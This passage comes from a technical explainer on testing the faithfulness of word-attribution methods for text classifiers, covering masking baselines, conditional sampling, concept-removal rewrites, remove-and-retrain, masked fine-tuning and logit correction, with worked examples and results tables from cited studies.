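| Random tokens | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.6 | 45.8 |

On the fine-tuned model, gradient length and occlusion clearly beat random tokens, while KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did not. On the off-the-shelf model, all the methods and random tokens were within a few points of one another, and on AG-News no method consistently beat random tokens. With only 200 texts per dataset, the order of the methods on this model is uncertain even with a good operator. The order can also depend on the measure used. With GPT-J as the editor on IMDB, gradient length needed slightly less masking than random tokens (43.6% against 45.8%) but changed fewer answers (43.5% against 55.5%).

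### Whether the editor favours some methods

The editors were trained on random masks and true labels, without any attribution scores, so they could bias the results towards a method only indirectly. An editor can replace "charming" with "terrible" if a method masks the adjective in "a charming film", but it has little room to change the sentiment if the method masks "of" in "a clear sense of purpose". A method that tends to select adjectives would therefore score well even if the classifier had relied on something else.

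The comparison with random tokens can't rule this out, since random tokens include many words like "of". A better control would select tokens using attribution scores computed for an unrelated sentiment classifier. If those scores did as well as the scores for Gemma, the test would be measuring which words are easy to edit.

Gradient length may have another advantage. It measures how much the output would respond to a small change in a token, in whatever direction has the most effect. The editor also changes tokens to move the output, although by large steps, so the test resembles gradient length more than it does methods that estimate a word's contribution. This brings back some of the circularity the editor was meant to avoid.

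Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor might exploit the classifier's shortcuts. If it could insert a shortcut into almost any gap, the choice of gap would hardly matter, and good and bad methods would get similar scores. The agreement between the three editors shows that the ranking doesn't depend on any one editor, but all three had the same kind of training and could share a bias.

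### Rankings that reverse

Hase and colleagues found that the ranking of LIME and Anchors on SNLI clearly reversed between ordinary BERT models and BERT models whose training had included altered inputs. Anchors searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the model's answer when the other words vary. The table gives sufficiency in percentage points (lower is better), with 95% confidence intervals, for these two methods and three other searches.

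| Method | Ordinary models | Models trained with altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 ± 2.02 | 27.08 ± 1.68 |
| Anchors | 11.93 ± 1.53 | 30.96 ± 1.87 |
| Gradient Search | 17.55 ± 1.47 | 33.98 ± 1.43 |
| Taylor Search | 6.91 ± 1.10 | 28.00 ± 1.46 |
| Random Search | −1.54 ± 0.96 | 15.38 ± 1.39 |

Anchors beats LIME on the ordinary models and loses to it on the others. The intervals for the two methods don't overlap in either group, though they come within 0.4 points of each other in the second. Because Anchors was slow, Hase and colleagues ran it on three to ten trained models, whereas they always ran LIME on ten.

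The test used attention masking in both columns, so the operator can't explain the reversal. One possible explanation, which Hase and colleagues favour, is that ordinary models respond erratically to nearly blank inputs, so a search can find sets of words that produce high confidence by accident. This fits the other rows, where Gradient Search and Taylor Search also lost their lead over LIME, and Random Search's lead shrank from about 22 points to 12.

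But the two columns come from different models. The additional training may have changed which words the models use, or how many they need, and either change could affect which explanation is best. Accuracy on SNLI fell by less than one point, but equally accurate models can use different words. The reversal is also an exception, since LIME had better sufficiency than Anchors on the other five datasets, and better comprehensiveness on all six, with both kinds of training.

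Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the model fixed and change only the operator. They keep the top 20% of tokens, alter the rest, and compare the result with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserve less of the model's confidence, so 50% is no better than chance. One operator deletes the other tokens. Another, called retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other texts, after filtering out words that indicate a label. Their explanation methods are the model's attention weights and the gradient. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, and in SST-2, the order of the two methods reversed:

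| Model and task | Operator | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | Deletion | 86.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | Retrieval infill | 42.6 | 83.4 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | Deletion | 59.8 | 52.8 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | Unknown-word token | 12.9 | 22.0 |

For Llama, an auditor using deletion would call both explanations faithful and slightly prefer attention, while one using infill would reject attention as worse than random. This result is more convincing than the GPT-2 result, which comes from only 100 sentences and a model that is poor at the task. GPT-2's accuracy on SST-2 ranged from 52% to 74% depending on the prompt, and changing the prompt alone also reversed the ranking of the two methods.

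Such large effects are uncommon. In tests of seven decoders on four tasks, switching between deletion and infill moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold in 5 of 28 cases. The median change was about three points, and only three changes exceeded 20. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating the gap as uncertainty. This is sensible, but neither operator gives the model ordinary text. In their example, infill turns a film review into "gorgeous a seductive an". *Back to the Baseline*, a 2025 paper, also finds that rankings depend heavily on the baseline in tests that remove or restore features.

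A ranking can also be wrong because the test removes different amounts of text for different methods. In a test called Soft-NS, each token stays in the text with a probability equal to its attribution score, s_i. On IMDB, random scores kept 80 words on average, integrated gradients 18 and Value Zeroing 8. Random scores came second out of eight methods. Huang and Chan corrected this by replacing each score with s_i^α and choosing α for each method so that

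(1/m) Σ s_i^α = π

where m is the number of tokens and π is the share to keep. With the same π for every method, random scores fell to last place on IMDB. No change of baseline was involved.

### Preferences on a task with nothing to learn

To look for disagreements that come from the attribution methods themselves, Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers on random sequences with random labels, which gave no reason to prefer one word over another. They made three datasets: one with the tokens "table", "the" and a full stop, one with full stops and commas, and one in which each punctuation mark appears once. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT and ten ModernBERT classifiers with different seeds and recorded the position and identity of the top-scored token in each test sequence. The highest scores favoured some positions.

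On ModernBERT classifiers trained on full stops and commas, the plain gradient very often picked the first token, whatever it was. Its position bias was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its lexical bias, the tendency to pick certain tokens over others, was 0.01. Integrated gradients picked more evenly across positions but picked full stops more often than commas, with a lexical bias of 0.10. The plain gradient's lexical bias is not always low, however. It was 0.56 on ModernBERT when each punctuation mark appeared once.

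The two models also differed, as these averages over six methods show:

| Dataset | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Lexical bias, BERT | Lexical bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Each mark once | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off because the model with less position bias tends to have more lexical bias. They compared only two models, so the pattern could equally be a coincidence of how those models were designed.

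In the same study, the method that differed most from the others always had the highest position bias. If most methods spread their choices fairly evenly across positions, the one furthest from an even spread will also be furthest from the rest, almost by definition. On a real task, the majority could share a flaw, so auditors should not distrust a method just because it disagrees with the others.

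Sufficiency and comprehensiveness didn't reveal these preferences. In the dataset where each mark appears once, both were close to zero for every method, including the heavily biased plain gradient. Such scores are expected when a classifier's output hardly depends on its input, because removing any token then changes little.

In the same experiment, Kamp and colleagues also provided a measurement missing from Hase and colleagues' argument about random seeds. They compared the top-scored positions in classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The average distance between two distributions was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, again on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance alone can't explain differences this large. Altered inputs can't be the whole cause, because the plain gradient doesn't use them and its scores also varied.

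The preferences were weaker on a task the models could learn. Kamp and colleagues trained both models to detect statements about causes in three-sentence texts, with the sentences in all six possible orders, and both models had an F1 score above 0.98. For most methods, the top-scored token was only slightly more likely to be in one sentence position than another, although BERT's explanations leaned towards the last sentence. Three sentence positions leave less room for bias than 20 token positions, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

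### Separating the baseline from the method

An auditor can separate disagreement caused by the attribution method from disagreement caused by the baseline by changing one at a time. In experiments on BERT by Bastings and colleagues, LIME and integrated gradients differed in precision by 13 points when both used the mask token. Changing only the baseline of integrated gradients moved its precision by up to 29 points. For those models, the choice of baseline could therefore cause more disagreement than the choice between the two methods.

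The plain gradient method has no baseline, so the baseline can't explain its preference for the first token. The baseline also can't fully explain why occlusion and LIME disagree when both use the same mask token. LIME removes many words at once, so the two methods differ whenever the effect of a word depends on its neighbours.

The zero vector alone can't explain why integrated gradients did worse than occlusion in the study by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh. Their occlusion method also set tokens to zero, and on the fine-tuned model it did nearly as well as gradient length. Integrated gradients also passes through scaled-down versions of the whole text, and the study used only five steps, although the method's inventors recommend 20 to 300. Repeating the test with more steps, and then with another baseline, would show which of these choices made integrated gradients' scores no better than random.

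## Remedies that choose a better replacement

An auditor's replacement for a word or phrase should remove the original's information and leave an input that resembles the training data. These goals conflict. Mask tokens remove a phrase completely, but a classifier's training texts normally contain none. A replacement that fits the context keeps the text natural, but the same context may reveal what the original phrase was.

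### Measuring the trade-off in images

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured both demands for 11 common baselines, using image classifiers and two popular tests of faithfulness, Deletion and Insertion. Deletion replaces an image's pixels with the baseline, starting with the highest-scored, and adds up the model's outputs along the way, so a lower total is better. Insertion starts with the baseline in place of every pixel and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a higher total is better. On ResNet-50, the Deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods depended heavily on the baseline.

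The best attribution method can change with the baseline, even for a linear model. Setting feature i to zero lowers the output by w_i x_i, so the Deletion total is lowest when the features with the largest w_i x_i are removed first. Occlusion, input × gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give this order. Picard and colleagues also consider a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, which changes the output by w_i/2 on average. The best order then depends only on the weights, and they conclude that the plain gradient, which equals w, is the best method.

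The two baselines favour different orders, but the conclusion about the plain gradient appears to rest on a sign error. Noise with a positive average raises the output when the weight is positive, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest total. For example, the program that ranks complaints has weights (2, 1) and input (3, 5), so its output starts at 11.

| Feature replaced first | Total with zeros | Average total with added noise |
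|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 5 + 0 = 5 | 12 + 12.5 = 24.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 6 + 0 = 6 | 11.5 + 12.5 = 24 |

The explanation that ranks "refund" first scores better when features are replaced with zeros, but when noise is added instead, the one that ranks the exclamation marks first scores better and the plain gradient gets the worse score. Adding noise is also a poor way to remove a feature here, because it changes a count of 3 to 3.5 on average.

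Picard and colleagues measured how much information a baseline removes by tracking the classifier's logits as the baseline covered more of the image. Low logits indicate little evidence for any class. They measured how unusual the altered image is by the distance from the classifier's internal representation of it to the nearest representation of a training image.

None of the tested baselines did well on both measures, and those that removed more information tended to produce stranger images. Most baselines were also not neutral inputs, since ResNet-50 often predicted a class with confidence when an image contained only the baseline.

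Insertion gave a much more stable ranking than Deletion on ResNet-50, but about 80% of the Insertion score came from steps at which the images were mostly out of distribution. The stable ranking may therefore mainly reflect which methods restore a familiar-looking image fastest.

Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline for each model. A program adjusts an image until the activations just before the model's last layer are as close to zero as possible. It keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average, so the result has some of the texture of a photograph. This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the others. But the comparison favours it, because near-zero activations before the last layer make large logits unlikely. A better trade-off also doesn't prove that Deletion with this baseline ranks attribution methods correctly.

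All these experiments used images, so the trade-off could be larger or smaller for text. The linear argument applies to any kind of input. The optimised baseline is harder to transfer to text, because a program can adjust pixels gradually but not words. It could adjust embeddings instead, but the result wouldn't correspond to any actual text. Text also allows deletion and attention masking, which don't insert a replacement.

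Another of their arguments does apply to text. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in the missing background, it paints more snow, the output barely changes, and the snow appears not to matter. If it fills in the missing dog, it may paint snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky". A language model that fills a gap in a text can make the same mistakes.

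### Input marginalisation

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) introduced a method of this kind for text in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. It is conditional sampling applied to one word at a time, with BERT supplying the probabilities:

p(y | x without x_i) = Σ p(v | rest of x) · p(y | x with v in place of x_i)

Here y is the class, and the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. The score of x_i is the log-odds of y for the original text minus the log-odds for this average, with logarithms to base 2.

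Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates 0.979 positive. Replacing the comma with a padding token lowers the rating to 0.890, so the comma gets a score of 2.53, although it conveys nothing about the film. BERT's candidate replacements include "a", which has a probability of 0.009 and gives a rating of 0.977, and "not", which has a probability of 0.002 and gives a rating of 0.457. If the comma itself had the remaining probability of 0.989, the weighted average rating would be 0.978 and the score only 0.07.

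BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, and computing the full sum takes one classifier run per token. Kim and colleagues skip tokens with a probability below 0.00001, which reduces the number of runs to an average of 791 per word and hardly changes the scores.

They compared marginalisation with padding on SST-2, where people have labelled the sentiment of individual words. In positive reviews, 72% of the positive words were among the ten highest-scored tokens with marginalisation and 64% with padding. Neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with marginalisation and 0.175 with padding. The second result is weaker evidence because marginalisation can lower the scores of all words, including important ones.

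### Words that the context gives away

As in the "Steven Spielberg's" example, conditional sampling can give a predictable word a low score even if the classifier relies on it. To see how low, let q be the probability that BERT puts the original word back, f the classifier's output for the original text, and m its average output with the other suggestions. The average after removal is qf + (1 − q)m, so the drop in probability is

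f − [qf + (1 − q)m] = (1 − q)(f − m)

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". When "hot" is masked, BERT restores it with a probability of 0.9997. Even if every other replacement lowered the classifier's output from 0.95 to 0.05, the average drop, weighted by BERT's probabilities, would be only about 0.0003. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights three times, and the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time.

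Such words are common. In the three datasets they tested, BERT's first guess was the missing word between 49% and 65% of the time.

In a bias audit, this can hide reliance on a cue that the text repeats. If a job application mentions "Mr Smith", BERT will almost always restore "his", so the pronoun will score close to zero even if the screening program relies on it.

The auditor could leave the original word out of the average, which gives f − m. That works when BERT has other plausible suggestions. For "hot", the next suggestion is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001, and Pham and colleagues object that such words make the text unnatural again. When the context determines a word, no single-word replacement can both hide it and sound natural. Removing "Mr" and "his" together is a better solution, if the auditor finds all the cues. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's trained editor avoids restoring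 the original by writing towards a different label.

Better language models don't solve this problem. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They count this as an improvement, since neither word expresses sentiment. But both words became easier to predict, so their scores would probably have fallen even if the classifier relied on them.

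Pham and colleagues also found that the main evidence for marginalisation came from a circular test, in which Kim and colleagues graded the scores by replacing the top-scored words with BERT's suggestions. The table shows the results of that test and of another that deletes the words instead. Lower numbers are better.

| Task | Words removed in the test by | Marginalisation | Occlusion by deletion |
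|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT's suggestions | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | BERT's suggestions | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. In tests that retrain the classifier after removing the top-scored words, marginalisation was no better than deletion. Hase and colleagues had also found that marginalisation gave poor accuracy, though under conditions that put it at a disadvantage.

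Natural replacements may be more useful when many words are missing. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while LIME's random deletions lowered it by 16 to 26. Filling LIME's gaps with BERT's suggestions slightly but consistently improved LIME's results in the retraining tests, but it did not make the scores agree more closely with the words that people had highlighted.

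### Averaging baselines or reporting each one

Another response to a doubtful baseline is to use many. Expected gradients computes integrated gradients for n baselines, usually drawn from the data, and averages the scores:

φ_i = (1/n) Σ IG_i(x, b⁽ᵏ⁾)

where IG_i(x, b⁽ᵏ⁾) is the score of feature i against the k-th baseline. According to *FRInGe* (2026), which reviews such methods, averaging makes the scores more stable.

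The choice of baselines still matters. In a linear model, averaging w_i(x_i − b_i) over several baselines gives the score against the average baseline. For the complaint program, the scores against (0, 0) and (2, 0) were (6, 5) and (2, 5). Their average is (4, 5), which ranks the exclamation marks first and hides the fact that "refund" ranks first against an empty message.

An average can also conceal two opposite effects. In this invented case, a hiring program rates an application from a 45-year-old, and the auditor changes only the age:

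| Age used as baseline | Probability of interview | Score of "45" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 |
| 65 | 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 |
| Average of the two | | 0.00 |

An auditor who counts only scores above 0.10 or below −0.10 would conclude from the average that age doesn't matter. The separate scores show that being 45 is a disadvantage compared with being 25 and an advantage compared with being 65, so the program favours younger applicants. If the auditor had drawn baselines from a pool in which 80% of applicants were 25 and 20% were 65, the average would have been −0.12 and the auditor would have concluded that age does matter, so the conclusion from the average depends on who else applied.

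*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises expected gradients because uninformative baselines count as much as informative ones and can dilute the result. The paper instead weights each baseline by how well it suits the input. Weighting wouldn't help here, since both ages are sensible baselines for different questions.

Averaging scores across baselines is appropriate when the differences between the baselines don't matter to the audit, as with several first names from the same group. When each baseline represents a different comparison, the auditor should report the scores separately. Choosing the comparisons in advance prevents the auditor from testing twenty and reporting only the one that supports the desired conclusion.

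### Rewriting the text to remove a concept

A language model can rewrite a whole text so that it no longer reveals a fact such as a person's gender. The rewrite can remove "Mr" and "his" together and keep the sentences fluent.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used GPT-4o to edit questions in this way. One question describes a rich man who is checking an oven and a low-income man who is asking for help with measurements, and asks who is incompetent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always answered that this was undetermined. Matton and colleagues then made two edits, with different results:

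- **Removing the men's wealth:** both GPT models often chose the man asking for help, while Claude's answer stayed the same.
- **Swapping the men's wealth:** both GPT models became more likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. For GPT-3.5, the probability more than doubled. Claude's answers didn't change.

The removal suggests that mentioning wealth made the GPT models decline to choose, which Matton and colleagues attribute to safety training. The swap reveals a bias against the rich man, the opposite of the usual stereotype. A single score for "wealth" would combine these two findings, so this example supports reporting each replacement separately.

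Rewriting can alter more than the chosen concept. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's responses and often guide its training. They added typing errors to film reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model penalized initial vowels.

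Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original attribute, and to compare the two rewritten versions:

effect = R(text rewritten twice) − R(text rewritten once)

where R is the reward and the original text has the attribute. The second version of that review started with a vowel again, had no typing errors and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Across the dataset, the estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more errors, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

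The correction works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the reward with or without the attribute. It would fail if GPT-4o made texts more formal when changing "she" to "he" but not when changing "he" to "she". Both versions are also in GPT-4o's style, so the result may not hold for text that people write.

An auditor can also reject bad rewrites. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), a language model relabels the concepts in each rewritten text. The procedure accepts the text if the target concept has changed and no more than a set number of other concepts have. In an example about a papaya, the rewrite must change the texture but not the colour, yet the limit is one unintended change. Colour is the only other concept, so that limit could never reject a rewrite for side effects. Even a limit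 of zero would catch only changes in the listed concepts, which are unlikely to include typing errors.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop concepts missing from a model's explanation from influencing its answer. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then removes from the question every concept that the explanation doesn't mention, and the first model answers the shortened question.

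This worked well when the unwanted influence was a separate sentence hinting at an answer. The correlation between a concept's measured effect and how often explanations mentioned it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. On questions about social bias, where the concepts are harder to separate, the correlation rose only from 0.780 to 0.786. Qwen3.5-9B mentioned different concepts each time it answered, so the procedure also removed different ones and created about as many hidden influences as it eliminated. Luo and colleagues also warn that removing one concept can change the meaning of the remaining text.

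**A test with known effects.** In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting on artificial job applications, medical posts and interviews with nurses. They specified how concepts such as gender, education and experience influence one another, and had GPT-4o write a text from each set of values. To create a reference text, they changed the value of one concept, updated the concepts that depend on it and had GPT-4o write the text again.

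Effects measured with a language model's edits had an average error of 0.55 relative to those measured with the reference texts, where zero is perfect. The edits put the effects of two changes in the right order only 49% of the time, about as often as guessing. Instead of editing, the best method searched existing texts for the most similar one with the desired value of the concept. It had an error of 0.34 and got the order right 74% of the time.

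Language models' edits did better than such searches on an earlier benchmark, where people wrote the reference texts by editing restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model can imitate human edits without reproducing how the data arose. The low scores also partly reflect which effect the benchmark measures. Changing gender in a reference application can also change the applicant's education and experience, which is appropriate if an auditor wants to measure gender's total effect. An auditor who wants to know whether a program treats equally qualified men and women differently needs those qualifications to stay fixed, so the reference texts are the wrong standard for that purpose.

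## Remedies that train or correct the model

A better replacement word makes the altered input less strange, but it doesn't change how the model responds to missing words. Researchers have tried to change that response by training models on texts with missing words or by correcting the models' outputs afterwards. These methods address the problem more directly, but an audit's conclusions about the changed model may not hold for the model that people use.

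### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues developed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to evaluate attribution methods. The researcher ranks the features of every training and test input by attribution score, removes the top 10%, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Repeating this with larger shares gives a curve of accuracy against the share of features removed. If accuracy falls faster than it does when random features are removed, the attribution method has found features that matter.

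This test takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every combination of attribution method and share of the input removed. At that rate, comparing four methods at nine levels takes 4 × 9 × 5 = 180 training runs. The test scores each method over a whole dataset, so an auditor can't use it to check whether the explanation of one rejected job application is right.

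ROAR can also give a good explanation a poor score when the data contain redundant words. Suppose a model relies on "dull", and every review with "dull" also contains "boring". After "dull" is removed, the retrained model uses "boring" instead and is just as accurate, so "dull" appears not to have mattered. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, addressed this with Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the scores after each round of masking and retraining. In the second round, "boring" gets the top score, and accuracy falls once it is masked too. They tested four attribution methods on eight datasets, using LSTMs and RoBERTa, and found that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

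Even with recomputed scores, the choice of which words to remove can reveal the label. Suppose the scores measure support for each review's correct label. Removing the top words then takes the praise out of positive reviews and the criticism out of negative ones. A new model could learn that a review with only criticism left is positive, and its accuracy would stay high even though the most important words were gone. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) also warns that ROAR's assessments contradict theoretical expectations and can mislead.

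*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) relates the accuracy measured in ROAR to the mutual information between the altered inputs and the labels, which determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The original model affects this mutual information only by influencing which words are removed. ROAR is therefore better suited to studying what a dataset contains than to auditing a particular model.

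### Training once on texts with gaps

Hase and colleagues proposed training a single model to handle texts with missing tokens, instead of training a new model for every test. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each text to the training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The method chooses tokens at random because computing real explanations during training would take hundreds or thousands of model runs per text.

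The method doubles the number of texts in each batch but needs only one training run. It made classifiers up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on altered inputs and lowered their accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. With 80% of the tokens removed, attention masking still beat the zero vector by 2.23 points, so the choice of removal operator still made some difference.

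Many explanations scored worse on these models, even beyond the SNLI comparison where the order of LIME and Anchors reversed. With Random Search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues favour the explanation that the reversal occurred because searches exploit the erratic responses of ordinary models, and the Random Search results fit this. The results for integrated gradients, which doesn't search, also fit. Its sufficiency improved on all five datasets in their main comparison, although its comprehensiveness improved only on SNLI.

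Counterfactual Training uses only intact texts and texts that have lost at least half their tokens. That suits sufficiency, but occlusion removes one word at a time, and the model has not been trained on texts missing only a few tokens. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) address this with masked fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random.

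They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on intact texts. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger model failed to converge on two artificial reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell when they masked every training text instead of leaving half intact.

Masking every token tested how the models handled gaps. This leaves only the length of the text, so a classifier should do about as well as one that always picks the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than that, which means they had an unwarranted bias toward some class. Models with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level.

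**Testing whether masked inputs are in distribution.** Random masking rarely removes all the sentiment words from a review and leaves the rest, but an attribution method may do exactly that. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore tested the masked texts with MaSF, a method from computer vision. It records how the model's internal values are distributed on randomly masked validation texts. For each new text, it computes a p-value for every internal value, which is small if that value would be unusual among the validation texts. It then combines these into one p-value for the text, and finally into one for the whole test set. The last step uses Simes's method:

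p = min over k of n · p₍ₖ₎ / k

Here n is the number of p-values and p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest. For three texts with p-values of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.60, the candidates are 0.06, 0.45 and 0.60, so the result is the smallest, 0.06. One slightly unusual text is not enough to bring the result below 0.05.

The masked test sets consistently passed only with masked fine-tuning. But passing doesn't prove that a text is in distribution, because the test assumes that it is and only looks for evidence against this. The researchers also had to explain two exceptions. A model with ordinary fine-tuning passed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and they suggest that it had too little training to forget the mask token. Some models with masked fine-tuning failed when every token was masked, which they put down to a shortage of such texts in the validation data. Both explanations are plausible, but they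 show that the test can't replace checking the model's outputs.

They then graded attribution methods by masking the top-scored tokens in steps. They recomputed the scores after each step, as in Recursive ROAR, but did not retrain the model. The table gives the results for SST-2, where zero means the method did no better than random masking. "Absolute" methods ignore whether a token counts for or against the answer, and can reach at most 100. Signed methods can exceed 100 because they can remove only the evidence for the answer, which pushes the model towards the wrong one.

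| Attribution method | Masked fine-tuning, signed | Masked fine-tuning, absolute | Recursive ROAR, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 171 | 55 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 106 | 45 | 33 |
| Gradient length | – | 40 | 26 |
| Input × gradient | −12 | 24 | 19 |

The two tests rank the three methods they share in the same order, but their rankings differ on bAbI-2, one of the reasoning tasks. There, integrated gradients came first of the three with masked fine-tuning and last with Recursive ROAR.

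Occlusion did best here, but the test has the circularity described earlier, because it masks tokens just as occlusion does. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also say that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. They didn't run their test on ordinary models, because they consider it invalid there, so this claim rests mainly on the argument that the fine-tuned model has learned to handle masks.

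Training on randomly masked texts removes artefacts, but it also changes what the attribution score measures. The training loss is lowest when the model's output for a masked text equals the share of each label among texts with the same visible words. A well-trained model therefore predicts the label from the remaining words, much as conditional sampling does, so a word that can be inferred from the context can again get a low score. An auditor of such a model still has to mask all the cues to a person's gender together.

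### Correcting the outputs instead of the model

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and correct its logits. Their method, MCal, rests on the idea that missingness bias, the shift towards some classes when parts of the input are missing, is mostly a fault in the final outputs. If z is the list of logits for an altered input, with one logit for each of m classes, the corrected list is

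R(z) = Wz + b

where W is an m × m table of numbers and b is a list of m numbers. For a question with four possible answers, that is 20 numbers to fit. The program fits them to pairs of an intact input x and an altered version x′ by minimising the average of

−ln softmax(W f(x′) + b)_c

Here f gives the logits, softmax turns them into probabilities, and c is the class the model predicted for the intact input. The correction therefore learns to recover that prediction, whether or not it was correct, from the model's output on the altered input.

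Take the earlier review with a 0.90 probability of being positive, which fell to 0.45 when the auditor masked "superb", although a model that handled gaps well would have given 0.60. Suppose the fit leaves the logits unscaled and adds 0.6 to the one for "positive":

| Masked word | Logits (positive, negative) | Probability of positive | After correction | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
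| "superb" | (0.0, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "the" | (1.1, 0.0) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

An auditor who flags scores above 0.10 no longer flags "the". The word still has a nonzero score because the same correction applies to every altered text and can't fit each one exactly.

The loss is convex in W and b, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. For one pair, the loss is ln Σ exp(u_k) − u_c, where u = Wz + b is the vector of corrected logits. The first term is convex in u, the second is linear in u, and u is linear in W and b.

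This guarantee is weaker when little of the input is missing. On intact inputs, the target is always the class with the highest logit, so scaling up all the logits keeps lowering the loss, and no finite scale minimises it. The fitted confidence then depends on when training stops, unless training penalises large values. Sridhar and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps and recommend such a penalty against overfitting.

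The bias grows with the share of missing features, so the paper recommends fitting a separate correction for each removal rate. For text, it used rates from 0% to 90% in steps of 10%, and each altered input gets the correction with the nearest rate. These steps are too coarse for occlusion on long texts. Masking one word in a 100-word review removes 1% of the words, so the altered review would get the 0% correction, which is meant for intact texts.

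With two classes, a single correction also has limited ability to change how words are ranked. If it multiplies the log-odds by a positive number and adds a constant, the constant cancels when two altered inputs are compared, and every Shapley score in log-odds is multiplied by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the auditor scores probabilities, uses several corrections or has more than two classes. Even then, corrections of this kind depend on which word is missing and where the gap is only through the effect on the logits.

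**Results on language.** Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, replacing words with "UNKWORDS". The table gives the missingness bias, which is zero when the model chooses each answer as often as it does on intact questions.

| Remedy | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
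| Fine-tuning on altered inputs | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Attention masking | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Platt scaling (a separate scale and shift per class) | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

MCal cut the bias by a factor of about 170 on MedQA and 21 on MedMCQA, and fitting it took at most five seconds on smaller tests. But MCal used a separate correction for each masking rate, while the fine-tuned model had trained only at a rate of 50%, so the comparison between them is uneven. With one correction for all rates, MCal typically did worse than retraining.

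The temperature scaling result on MedMCQA looks like an error. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, so it can't change which answer scores highest, and its bias should equal the uncorrected model's. Its bias was close to that on MedQA, at 0.157, but was 0.781 on MedMCQA.

The method's loss also makes low missingness bias very likely. At the minimum of the loss, the average corrected probability of each class equals the share of intact inputs that the model assigned to that class. This doesn't guarantee low bias, because the bias formula counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities, but a method fitted to match class shares should do well on a test of class shares. For an audit, it matters more whether the attribution scores improve.

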